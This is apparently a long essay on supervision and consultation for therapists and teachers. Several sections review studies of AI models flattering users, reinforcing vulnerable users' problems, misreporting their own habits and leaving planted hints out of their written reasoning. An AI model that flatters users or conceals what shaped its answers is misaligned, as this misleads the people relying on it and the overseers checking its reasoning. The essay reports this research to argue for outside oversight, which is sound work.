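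In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) draw on clinical supervision to argue that AI models need external observation for the same reason even the most capable clinicians do. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers during training, and if the same commercial incentives shaped both, alignment is "effectively supervising itself". Supervision of clinicians is less universal than they suggest, but their point about training doesn't depend on that.

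Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is in personal advice from AI and how it affects people. In the preprint, they gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. *Science* published the study in March 2026 (Mountain View Voice, *That's a great point*, 2026), and the figure in that version was 49%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*.

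Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that disagreed with them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

| Difference made by the sycophantic model | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
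| --- | --- | --- |
| How far participants thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The middle column probably overstates the effect, since people can easily change their minds about a quarrel they never had. Both experiments measured intentions straight after the exchange and did not check whether participants later apologised. They also compared two kinds of model, so part of the gap may come from the critical model persuading people to give up their position.

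The last row matters most for the argument about blind spots. The woman in the divorce case is the only person in her conversation with a companion, and people in her position rated flattering replies as better and placed more trust in the model that gave them. If the developer trains on such ratings, her approval strengthens the bias toward flattery.

### Supportive replies that feed a problem

A reply that most people would call kind can also do harm. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, built a test called SIM-VAIL to look for exchanges in which support strengthens whatever keeps the user unwell. For instance, a user who fears abandonment asks an AI companion whether it will always be there. It promises that it will, and she feels better, but the next night she needs to ask again.

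In SIM-VAIL, one AI model plays the user, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third scores how concerning each reply is. Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Concern scores rose as the conversations went on, and were highest for users with psychosis or mania. The chatbots gave less concerning replies when simulated users without a vulnerability made the same kinds of request. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok was the exception.

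The simulated users were designed to provoke a failure, so the results don't measure how often real conversations go wrong. Companies have since released newer models than the nine tested. The scoring model's ratings correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. That is reassuring about the scoring model, but the 0.41 also means that clinicians often disagree about which replies are worrying.

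Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Scores stayed about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale for the next five exchanges. The effect of rewriting a single message was small, but it didn't fade noticeably over those exchanges, so an outsider who steps in early could change how a conversation develops.

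### Whether models can detect their own sycophancy

A model that could reliably notice when it was flattering someone would have less need for an outsider to check it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models rate themselves on 300 items about typical AI behaviour, including sycophantic agreement, while 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.09, and the true value could well be zero, so a model's account of its habits is almost no guide to them. A model might be better at recognising flattery in a particular reply, which is a different task.

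Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to that. They wrote 60 disputes between two people, gave the model both sides in full and changed only which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.34 logits, a measure of how strongly a model prefers one answer to another. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.94 logits. You can know you have a bias without knowing how large it is, so a therapist who has just discovered his own might overcorrect in the same way and start arguing the husband's case.

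Showing the model the verdict of a copy of itself that hadn't been told which side was the user's worked much better. Even then, GPT-4.1 followed the copy more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor infer that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The original bias could equally explain the gap, by making verdicts against the user seem less convincing.

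Reading a model's written reasoning is of limited help. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted hints towards wrong answers in multiple-choice questions for 11 models. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint only 20.7% of the time, but when asked afterwards whether they had noticed one, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and left them out. His follow-up question was leading, though, and a sycophantic model would tend to say yes. When he told models in advance to report any hints, they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none.

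*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning usually made models less sycophantic. In some cases it made the sycophancy harder to see, because the model reached the user's preferred answer through a one-sided argument that ignored the trade-offs. Models were more sycophantic on questions without a correct answer, and whether to leave a husband is one of those questions. Some of the models were as old as GPT-3.5, so the rates are out of date, but a fluent one-sided argument would be no easier to spot from a better model.

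These results support outside checks on AI models, under the same conditions as for therapists. The outsider has to see enough of the conversation. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who saw enough to notice an AI coach drifting towards its clients' view of other people. The outsider's errors also have to differ from the first model's, which is far from certain if the outsider is another model.

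A developer checking a model can rerun a conversation, whereas a supervisor cannot repeat five months of therapy with the husband as the client. The developer could take the wife's messages to her companion, rewrite them so that the husband is telling the same facts, and see whether its replies now favor him.

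## Judging whether supervision improves practice

A therapist could in principle benefit from a supervisor whose errors differ from his own. It is harder to establish whether clients benefit, because supervision has to change the therapist, who has to change the treatment, which then has to change the client. In the divorce case, the rehearsal with his supervisor would have to make the therapist more ready to take responsibility for his remark. He would then have to do so in the next session, and the client would have to reach a view of her marriage that was more her own. According to *Outcomes Framework for Supervision*, an article from the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, after more than half a century of research we still know little about whether clients benefit.

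### Why each step is hard to measure

Researchers can ask therapists whether their practice has changed, but therapists rate their own work generously. A written test is more objective, though a therapist can know what to do and still not do it. The best evidence is recordings of sessions rated by someone who doesn't know whether the therapist had supervision, which requires clients' consent and trained raters. The result can depend on which measure is used. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Beidas and colleagues in which more supervision was associated with better skills but not with greater knowledge.

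It is also unclear how much clients benefit when a therapist's technique improves. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues that found almost no relationship between patients' outcomes and either the therapist's competence or adherence to the treatment method. A smaller meta-analysis, by Zarafonitis and colleagues, found a small correlation for competence and none for adherence. A supervisor may therefore succeed in teaching something that makes little difference to the client. Supervision might also help clients by strengthening the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between therapist and client and their agreement on what they are trying to do. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies of the alliance and outcome, so researchers have at least examined that link thoroughly.

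The client's sister, lawyer and husband also influence her. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* attributes only 5.8% of the variation in patients' outcomes to differences between therapists. Of the 61 therapists in that analysis, 43 were statistically indistinguishable from the average.

A rough calculation shows that even when supervision works, its effect on patients may be small and easy to miss. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If therapists account for 5.8% of the variation in patients' outcomes, the patients of a therapist who is one standard deviation better than average do about 0.24 standard deviations better (the square root of 0.058). If supervision made a therapist half a standard deviation more effective, which would be a considerable achievement, that therapist's patients would gain only about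 0.12 standard deviations.

### Trials that compare supervision with supervision

Trainee therapists in many countries must have supervision, so researchers can't easily leave a group of them without it. Many trials compare two kinds of supervision instead. Suppose each kind raises therapists' ratings from 50 to 60. The trial would show no difference between the groups, although both kinds worked. Only a comparison with unsupervised therapists, whose ratings stayed at 50, would show that supervision added ten points.

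A control group is active if it receives some other supervision and passive if it receives none. In the active comparisons that Schreyer and colleagues found, the two kinds of supervision often differed mainly in their technology. For example, researchers compared discussing a video of a session afterwards with "bug-in-the-eye" supervision, in which the supervisor watches the session live and types comments on a screen that only the therapist can see.

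Patients in a control group can benefit from supervision too. Andersson and colleagues randomised patients rather than therapists, so each therapist discussed some patients in supervision and not others. The patients who were discussed did slightly worse than the rest. One explanation is that therapists applied what they had learned to all their patients, which would be good for the patients but would hide the effect the trial was designed to measure.

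### The pooled results

Schreyer and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2025 and found 32, covering 1,614 supervisees. Twenty-one had a control group, and 13 had data usable in a meta-analysis. Supervision averaged nine sessions over 13 weeks, which is short compared with the years a therapist and supervisor may spend together.

Each effect is a Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0 means the groups did equally well. The g of 0.47 for competence means the average supervised therapist scored above roughly 68% of the control group. For symptoms, a negative g is good because it means the patients of supervised therapists had fewer of them.

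The 95% interval beside each figure is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the process many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, supervision may have made no difference, but the data don't establish that.

| Outcome | All comparisons | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
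| Therapists' competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Therapeutic alliance | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |
| Patients' symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28 | −0.11 |

The overall figures for competence and alliance are hard to interpret because they average two kinds of comparison. Supervision improved both outcomes by a wide margin relative to passive controls, which test whether it is better than nothing. There was next to no difference in the comparisons with active controls, which test one kind of supervision against another. However, these subgroups contain only three or four comparisons each, and the gap between passive and active controls could be due to chance (p = 0.097 for competence and 0.074 for alliance).

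The table omits the intervals for symptoms in the two subgroups because the published ones can't be right. An interval of this kind should be centered on its estimate. Schreyer and colleagues print −0.54 to 0.33 beside the estimate of −0.28, but that range is centered on about −0.11. Beside the estimate of −0.11 they print −0.62 to 0.07, which is centered on about −0.28. The two intervals were probably swapped. The running text gives a third version, and *Correction* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2026) fixed only a reference and some missing names. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is significant whichever interval belongs to it.

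The overall effect on symptoms just misses statistical significance, and the estimate may still be too high. By the calculation above, supervision would have to make therapists a full standard deviation more effective to produce an effect of 0.24 on patients. Beginners may have that much room to improve, but that seems a lot to expect from nine sessions.

When Schreyer and colleagues left out trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the effect on competence rose to 0.74 (0.20 to 1.29). At least two of the excluded trials had active controls, so removing them would probably have raised the average however many sessions they had included. The increase therefore doesn't establish that supervision needs time to work.

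Only three of the 32 studies had a low risk of bias. All 16 non-randomised studies had a serious or critical risk, mostly because the researchers had not published a plan in advance, which left them free to report whichever results looked best. Most of the randomised trials raised some concerns for similar reasons. Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes. Supervision probably improves how therapists work compared with having none, but the evidence that patients benefit is weaker, and no type of supervision has proved better than the others.

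### Depressed clients with and without supervised therapists

In 2006 Bambling and colleagues published one of the few randomised trials with an unsupervised group. Of the therapists, who were treating clients with major depression, 34 had supervision focused on the process of building an alliance, 31 had supervision in the skills of building one, and 38 had no supervision. *Empirical research in clinical supervision*, a systematic review, reports that depression fell and the alliance grew stronger in every group, but clients whose therapists had supervision were more satisfied and less likely to drop out.

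The groups already differed after the first therapy session. That is early for supervision to have had much effect, so the therapists' preparation before treatment may explain part of the result. Schreyer and colleagues add that adherence to the treatment was unrelated to symptoms or the alliance in this trial. Any benefit clients got from supervision therefore probably didn't come from closer adherence.

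In a trial by Monson and colleagues, supervision that included listening to audio of sessions improved patients' symptoms hardly more than no supervision. The researchers suspected that listening took time the group needed to discuss cases. Recordings reveal what a therapist leaves out, but it may be better for supervisors to listen to them before the meeting.

### Differences between supervisors

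Another approach is to compare outcomes for clients whose therapists have different supervisors. Rousmaniere and colleagues estimated in 2016 that supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in client outcomes. Whipple and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors at a university counselling centre, and again found less than 1%.

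The estimate measures differences between supervisors, so it doesn't show that supervision has almost no effect. If every supervisor helped her therapists' clients by the same amount, supervisors would account for none of the variation, however large that amount was. The result does suggest that changing supervisors would make little difference to the average client's symptoms, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the centre abolished supervision.

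Keum and Wang's 2021 meta-analysis examined how what happens within supervision, such as the quality of the relationship, relates to the process and outcome of therapy. According to Schreyer and colleagues, the meta-analysis found a small but significant correlation, which varied widely in size between studies. Park, Ha and colleagues, in *Relationship Between the Supervisory Working Alliance and Outcomes*, likewise found that supervisees who got on better with their supervisors reported better relationships with their clients.

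Good supervision could explain why a therapist has good relationships with both supervisors and clients, but a therapist who gets on with people also tends to have both, and a cheerful one may simply describe both generously. In *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy*, a study of trainees, therapists who thought their clients had improved more were also more satisfied with their supervision (r = 0.50). The therapists gave both ratings, so the correlation may be due as much to their outlook as to their supervisors.

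### Whether supervision prevents misconduct

Symptom scores can't show whether supervision improves therapists' conduct, because a client can finish therapy less depressed and still have left her husband because of her therapist's opinion. The meta-analyses above don't measure ethical breaches, and there seems to be little or no direct evidence that supervision or close colleagues prevent them.

The indirect argument for supervision is that isolated practitioners burn out, and that exhausted people working alone make worse decisions. Some evidence supports the part about exhaustion. Schreyer and colleagues cite a survey by Forshammar Geisler and colleagues in which therapists who had regular supervision reported fewer symptoms of exhaustion. But exhaustion may also lead therapists to cancel supervision, so the survey can't show which came first.

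*Enablers of and barriers to high quality clinical supervision among occupational therapists* (Martin, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) describes isolation in Queensland, where a practitioner's nearest professional colleague may be hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The nine therapists interviewed valued hearing another perspective and being able to reach a supervisor between sessions. Those who had supervision by telephone found it easier if they had met the supervisor in person. We can't tell from these findings whether isolated therapists break more rules.

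Counting complaints would not show whether supervision improves practice. Many clients never complain, and a supervisor may uncover breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so supervision could raise the number of complaints while improving conduct. Therapists with something to hide may also choose to work alone, so isolation could be associated with misconduct without causing it.

A randomised trial could deal with these problems. It would need experienced therapists who are not already required to have supervision, such as licensed therapists in California. For several years, half would get regular supervision and the other half would get the same number of hours of ordinary training. Assessors who didn't know each therapist's group would survey clients and review recordings. They should also ask about harm caused by supervisors.

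Testing whether supervision prevents serious breaches would be difficult because the trial would need so many therapists. Suppose 2% of therapists commit a serious breach each year and supervision halves that. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, the trial would need about 2,300 therapists in each group, more than all the supervisees in Schreyer and colleagues' 32 studies. If it instead counted a lesser lapse that 20% of therapists commit, which might be pressing an opinion on a client's marriage, and supervision halved that, about 200 in each group would be enough. The smaller trial is feasible, but it wouldn't show whether supervision also prevents serious breaches.

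### What an institution can measure for itself

A clinic can begin by checking whether supervision takes place. Queensland's public health service expects allied health staff to have an hour of supervision a week in their first two years, an hour a fortnight until their fifth and an hour a month after that. Any service with such a rule can count how many of the expected sessions happened.

An organisation can also ask staff what they think of their supervision. *Clinical supervision effectiveness in NHS nursing, medical and allied health professionals* used a 26-item questionnaire, the MCSS-26, with staff in Britain's health service. Choice of supervisor, session frequency and session length all predicted the scores, and a manager can change these. Community staff gave higher scores than ward staff (79.0 against 72.5). But the questionnaire measures supervisees' opinions, and supervisees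 often fail to recognise bad supervision.

AAMFT proposes a scorecard for tracking clients' progress, which therapist and supervisor review at every meeting. In its example, the therapist and supervisor of Mia, a 16-year-old with anorexia from a violent home, tracked her weight and the number of visits home without an incident, and set a target for each. This keeps the discussion on the client and would reveal a decline that the therapist had not mentioned. But AAMFT goes too far in treating Mia's weight gain as a sign that the supervision was effective, since she also had a paediatrician, social workers and a safe place to live.

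A clinic can better judge whether a change in supervision causes improvement by introducing it at different times for different staff. *Changing the Focus of Social Work Supervision* describes a study that did this with 161 clients and 16 weekly measurements. If clients improve each time their own worker switches to the new style, whatever the date, a general trend is unlikely to explain it. The evidence that depression fell was mixed. The researchers also had raters listen to random two-minute extracts from the supervision sessions, a check that a supervisor could do on her own sessions in an afternoon. Under the old style, the raters heard no client-focused questions.

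A small clinic is unlikely to detect an effect of supervision on clients' symptoms. Even if the true effect is 0.24 standard deviations, the clinic would need about 270 clients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Clients of the same therapist tend to have similar results, which raises the number to nearly 500 per group if each therapist sees 15 of them. A clinic with a dozen therapists would learn more from checking whether supervision changes what therapists do in sessions.

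To judge conduct, the service could survey clients anonymously some months after therapy ends, asking whether the therapist ever pushed them towards a decision. It could also count how often therapists bring their own possible mistakes to supervision. If that number rises in the first year, the manager should be slow to conclude that standards have fallen, because therapists may just be mentioning mistakes they would previously have kept to themselves.

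## Deciding when to consult and recording it

Therapists without regular supervision must decide for themselves which cases need a second opinion. The professional associations all encourage them to ask for one, some more firmly than others.

### What four associations require

The American Psychological Association (APA) is the least demanding. Under its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists deciding how to act "may" consult others in the field. The preamble goes further by including a commitment to consult about ethical problems, but APA describes the preamble as aspirational and does not enforce it.

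The American Counseling Association (ACA) *Code of Ethics* (2014) mostly describes what counselors do, without using "must" or "should". For instance, they "take reasonable steps to consult" when they have questions about their ethical obligations. Since ACA judges complaints against these standards, counselors are in effect required to take those steps. BACP uses the word "must", and its members have to be able to show that they regularly consult their supervisors about ethical dilemmas.

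The National Association of Social Workers (NASW), which prefers the word "should", says in *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Colleagues* that social workers should seek advice whenever that is in their clients' best interests. The same page says that supervisors "should not" have sexual contact with the people they supervise, so NASW evidently doesn't use the word for mere suggestions.

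| Association | Doubt about one's own competence | Ethical conflict | Danger to the client or others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APA | Consultation is one of the things that competence can rest on | May consult | General wording only |
| ACA | Must take reasonable steps to seek peer supervision | Must take reasonable steps to consult | Must consult if unsure whether confidentiality still applies |
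| BACP | Must discuss competence with particular client groups in supervision | Must consult the supervisor regularly | Must follow the law on reporting; no separate rule on consulting |
| NASW | Should consult when it serves the client | Should consult, if necessary before deciding | General wording only |

The ACA Code of Ethics is the most specific about danger. Counselors may break confidentiality to protect a client or an identified person from serious and foreseeable harm, and they should consult other professionals if they doubt that this exception applies. If a terminally ill client is considering hastening their own death, the counselor may keep this confidential if the law allows, but only after seeking consultation or supervision.

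These rules don't guarantee a quick answer. ACA's advice service for members typically takes up to three business days to reply, according to ACA's *Ethical & Professional Standards*. That might be soon enough in the divorce case, where the therapist has a week, but a counselor whose client is threatening somebody tonight needs a colleague they can phone immediately.

Two of the four codes are due for replacement. APA (2024) circulated a draft in December 2024 and took comments until March 2025. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* advertised an August 2026 session on the current draft. NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) reported that ACA planned to adopt its new code in the fall of 2026, with separate guidelines on artificial intelligence and record keeping. ACA (2026) then took the draft offline while a task force finished it. ACA's *Press Release*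 (2026) page listed no new code up to 2 November, so the 2014 version probably still applies.

The consultation rules matter more in the United States than in Britain, where BACP members have supervision throughout their careers. American therapists' compulsory supervision largely ends when they get their licence. The ACA still expects them to seek peer supervision, but they have to arrange it themselves.

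### From the first doubt to the phone call

Suppose the therapist in the divorce case is licensed in California, is divorced himself and has no supervisor. He has recognised something his client said as his own sentence, and this is his trigger to consult.

Most of ACA's triggers are doubts of this kind, but a few are events. A counselor is supposed to take precautions such as consultation before accepting a client he already knows, attending a client's wedding or visiting a client's sick relative in hospital. A rule like this protects even a counselor who feels no doubt, because these events are easy to notice.

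The therapist should write down his question before he chooses whom to ask, since the question determines who is qualified to answer it. A lawyer can tell him what he has to report, and if the client seems afraid, a specialist in domestic violence can tell him what he may be missing. NASW's *Highlighted Revisions to the Code of Ethics* mentions ethics committees, regulators, knowledgeable colleagues, supervisors and lawyers as possible consultants for social workers. NASW also wants them to consult only people with demonstrated competence in the subject. For the divorce case, that means an experienced therapist, preferably one who doesn't share his views on marriage.

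He could put the question badly:

> "I have a client who's finally ready to leave a dreadful husband. I've told her it's her decision. That's all right, isn't it?"

Almost any colleague would say yes. He has described the husband as a fact, left out his own part and asked for reassurance. A better version takes longer:

> "A client is close to leaving her husband, whom I've never met. She now repeats three remarks about him that I made, according to my notes. I'm divorced, and I may be taking her side. She could see a lawyer within days, and I see her on Thursday. Should I raise this before she goes, and what else would you want to know?"

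The second version gives the colleague something to disagree with and identifies the client no more than the first does. ACA forbids counselors to tell a colleague anything that could reasonably identify the client, unless the client has consented or they can't avoid it. Both ACA and NASW limit what practitioners share to what the consultation needs. The colleague needs to know that the therapist made the remarks, but not the client's name, employer or hometown. The therapist can't cite the client's privacy as a reason to leave out that he made them, because that is a fact about him.

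He then has to listen, which is harder if he has already half decided. The colleague may ask whether the client is afraid of her husband. If he doesn't know, the call has been useful even before the colleague gives any advice. In this case the colleague advises him to wait until the client has seen the lawyer, because raising the matter now might shake the client's confidence just when she needs it. He disagrees, because a first meeting with a lawyer can start things that are hard to stop, and he decides to raise it on Thursday.

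### Writing down the reasons

ACA expects counselors who face an ethical dilemma to use a decision-making model and, as appropriate, document it. The model may include consulting others, checking the relevant standards and laws, listing possible actions, and weighing their risks and benefits. Counselors can choose the model, but ACA expects it to withstand public scrutiny.

BACP provides six questions, which can also serve as a form for the record. Our therapist isn't a member, but he can still use them.

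| BACP's question, in brief | The therapist's entry |
| --- | --- |
| What are the ethical issues? | I may have influenced her view of her marriage. She repeats three of my remarks. |
| How will the person affected take part, and if she won't, why not? | I will raise it with her on Thursday. She agrees easily, so a quick "no, it's my own view" won't settle it. |
| Which factors within the work matter? | Five months of weekly sessions. I have heard only her side. My own divorce. |
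| Which factors outside it matter? | The lawyer. The husband, whom this affects and who can't answer. |
| What did I decide and do, with what outcome, and does it fit the principles? | To speak before she sees the lawyer, out of respect for her right to decide. Outcome to follow. |
| How did I review it, and with whom? | Phoned a colleague on Monday for 20 minutes (name in my diary). She would wait. I won't, because the first legal steps may be hard to undo. |

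BACP's advice on involving clients, which accompanies the form, puts reflection with a supervisor or colleagues third of five steps, before the member applies the law and the principles, though only "as appropriate and if time allows". The form itself could easily be read as putting consultation last, after the decision. NASW states the order more clearly, calling for proper consultation "before making a decision" when a social worker can't reconcile the code with the law or an agency's policy.

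BACP asks for enough detail to explain the decision and the reasoning behind it, which in this case includes the colleague's objection and the therapist's answer to it. Of all the entries, a therapist would be most tempted to shorten the one about the colleague, to "discussed with colleague", which would imply that she agreed.

### Who answers for the decision

The colleague has heard a 20-minute account from one person. She has never met the client, has no agreement with her and can't check on Thursday whether he did what he said. He can ignore her advice, as he partly did, so it would be odd to hold her responsible for the result. If giving advice made colleagues liable for the outcome, few would give it, and therapists would be tempted to consult about everything to hand over responsibility. A trainee's supervisor is in a different position because she has authority over the work.

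If a client sues, the court will usually ask whether the therapist met the standard of care, the care a competent practitioner would have given in the same circumstances. The APA defines "reasonable" similarly, as the prevailing judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances, given what the psychologist knew or should have known at the time.

A record of the consultation helps him by showing what he knew on Monday, before anyone could judge him by how the divorce turned out. It is also some evidence of what his peers would have done, since at least one of them heard the facts and replied. BACP tells members they may need their written rationale for courts or professional conduct panels.

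The record isn't a defence in itself. One colleague's opinion is not the prevailing judgment of a profession, and it means little if he misinformed her. A note that she advised waiting could even hurt him if Thursday goes badly, although his reasons for disagreeing would then matter a great deal. The ethics codes don't determine legal liability either. The APA does not intend its code as a basis for civil liability, and the ACA says that breaching its standards doesn't necessarily mean breaking the law.

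### How consultations go wrong

A therapist may unknowingly choose a consultant who will agree with him, because the colleague he finds easiest to talk to often thinks as he does. More deliberately, he may keep calling colleagues until one approves. If 80% of competent colleagues would object to his plan and he asks five of them independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will approve (1 − 0.8⁵). If his file mentions only that one, it will look like a record of good practice. He can guard against both problems by choosing a consultant before he needs one and by recording every call he makes.

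A practitioner can also consult a colleague after acting. This may still help to repair something, but the colleague will probably be gentler, knowing that criticism can't change what was done. An honest note gives the times of both the session and the call.

The easiest mistake for a practitioner to make when consulting a colleague is to leave out an awkward fact, and this is also the hardest mistake to detect from the record. Practitioners can ask themselves which detail they would least like the colleague to learn from the client, and then mention it.

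These precautions don't help a therapist who doesn't notice that a case is hard. The ACA's clauses apply when counselors "have questions", are "in doubt" or are "uncertain". A therapist who has spent five months subtly turning a client against her husband, and thinks the sessions are going well, hasn't broken any of these clauses.

### Whether AI models recognise doubt

Practitioners can meet a duty to consult only if they can pause and recognise that they are unsure. The closest behaviour researchers have measured in AI models is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that information is missing.

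*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including many that a careful person wouldn't simply answer because they rested on a false premise or left out a necessary fact. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

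Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always worthwhile. They propose deducting points for errors. If an error loses three points, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%.

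Judging by OpenAI's own figures, developers can change this behaviour a good deal. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini abstained 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and was wrong on 26%. The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers (22% against 24%), so almost all of the improvement came from not guessing. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and current ones may do better.

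It is uncertain how far this carries over to personal advice. A model can be more or less confident of the answer to a factual question, but when the woman in the divorce case asks whether her husband has always been cold, her companion has only her account to go on. The mismatch Contreras found between models' self-ratings and their behaviour adds to the doubt. An instruction to speak up may also produce false alarms, as it did in Mehta's test, and a user would soon find it easy to ignore a companion that questioned every remark about her husband.

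Consulting also requires someone to ask, so abstaining is only the first step. The therapist who recognised his doubt could ring a colleague, but the bots that Clark tested typically had no way to reach anyone. Developers can add an alarm that doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty, but someone still has to decide in advance what should trigger it.

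## Running a peer group for clinicians or teachers

A therapist in a peer group doesn't have to decide whether a case is doubtful enough to call someone about, because the next meeting is already scheduled. He still chooses which case to bring. How his colleagues respond depends on the kind of group, and in the best-known kind, they try not to tell him what to do.

### A Balint group, step by step

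In the 1950s the Hungarian psychoanalyst Michael Balint and his wife Enid started seminars in London for general practitioners (GPs) who wanted to understand the psychological side of their work. Salinsky (2009) describes groups of nine or ten doctors who met weekly for years, with an analyst as leader and no lectures. At first Balint had the doctors hold long interviews with their problem patients, but the groups later turned to what happens between doctor and patient in an ordinary short appointment. Most British doctors were sceptical, but according to *Balint group work in medical education in China*, clinicians and medical schools in more than 25 countries have adopted the method.

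Salinsky (2003) describes an hour-long group he ran for trainee GPs. He asks who has a patient to talk about, and a volunteer tells the story from memory, without notes or interruption. He also listens for anxiety or helplessness in her voice. The others then ask a few questions of fact, such as how old the patient is or whether he has a partner. Questions about feelings or motives have to wait. An interview from the MGH Institute, a health-professions school in Boston, gives "How do you think that made them feel?" as an example of a question the leader should gently postpone.

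The presenter now moves her chair back a few inches and says nothing for 15 or 20 minutes, a step that German groups introduced. In an online group, she mutes herself and backs away from the camera. The others imagine how the patient feels, what he wants from the doctor and how they would feel in her place. She then rejoins them and says what she made of the discussion. The leader thanks her and asks for a follow-up report when she is ready, but doesn't sum up or recommend anything.

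One of Salinsky's trainees, Lucy, presented the case of Yvette, a 27-year-old who kept bringing a complicated skin rash to Saturday emergency clinics. When Lucy explained that she should book a weekday appointment, Yvette called her "a discompassionate bitch". The group sympathised with Lucy and went straight on to discuss how doctors can teach patients not to misuse emergency clinics. After a while Salinsky asked why Yvette might have behaved like this. One member guessed that she had a stressful job where people treated her badly. Others called her completely self-centred, and people smiled when they heard that she was single. Salinsky asked how Yvette had felt as she left. The group came to agree that she was unhappy and ashamed of her skin, and perhaps jealous of a successful woman her own age. When he asked what they would do if Yvette were their sister, one suggested a slap, but others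 then talked more seriously about what she needed. Lucy said at the end that she was willing to see Yvette again and wasn't frightened of her. Salinsky doesn't report whether she did. Lucy spoke several times during the discussion, so Salinsky evidently didn't insist on her silence that day.

The leader's main task is to keep the group focused on one doctor and one patient, usually by asking everyone open questions. If the members seem to have forgotten the patient, he may speak for her and say how lost and abandoned he would feel in her position. He also protects the presenter from cross-examination and helps anyone who is struggling to get into the discussion.

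Salinsky gives several reasons for holding back advice. He compares it to making a diagnosis before starting treatment. Questioning the presenter also leaves members less time to notice their own reactions, which may help her understand the patient. And advice can let the group escape an uncomfortable case, for instance by recommending a specialist so that the doctor can see less of the patient. These reasons are good when a GP will be seeing someone for years, but weaker when a decision is due. The therapist in the divorce case might leave a Balint group with a better idea of why his client agrees with him so readily, and still not know whether to raise it on Thursday.

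### Groups that advise and groups that experiment

A structured peer consultation group would give him an answer, or several. Rothwell and colleagues cite a 2012 comparison by Borders in which such groups differed in size, structure, goals and whether they had a leader. In a typical meeting, he would start with a question, such as "Should I tell her before she sees the lawyer?" His colleagues could ask him anything relevant, including why he made the remarks. Each would then say what they would do and why, and he would tell them what he had decided. The group could also ask one member to listen as the client and another as the husband, who otherwise has nobody to speak for him.

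Teachers in a learning community work on their lessons more than on particular pupils. The best-tested version is Embedding Formative Assessment, a two-year programme for English secondary schools by Dylan Wiliam and Siobhan Leahy. Formative assessment means finding out what pupils have understood and changing the teaching to suit. Speckesser, Runge and colleagues (2018) give the agenda of the monthly 75-minute meeting in *Embedding Formative Assessment*. After ten minutes of introduction and warm-up, the teachers spend 25 minutes reporting what they have tried in class since the last meeting. They study new techniques for 20 minutes, plan what to try next for 15, and use the last five to sum up. Between meetings, pairs of teachers watch at least 20 minutes of each other's lessons.

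| | Balint group | Structured peer consultation | Teacher learning community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
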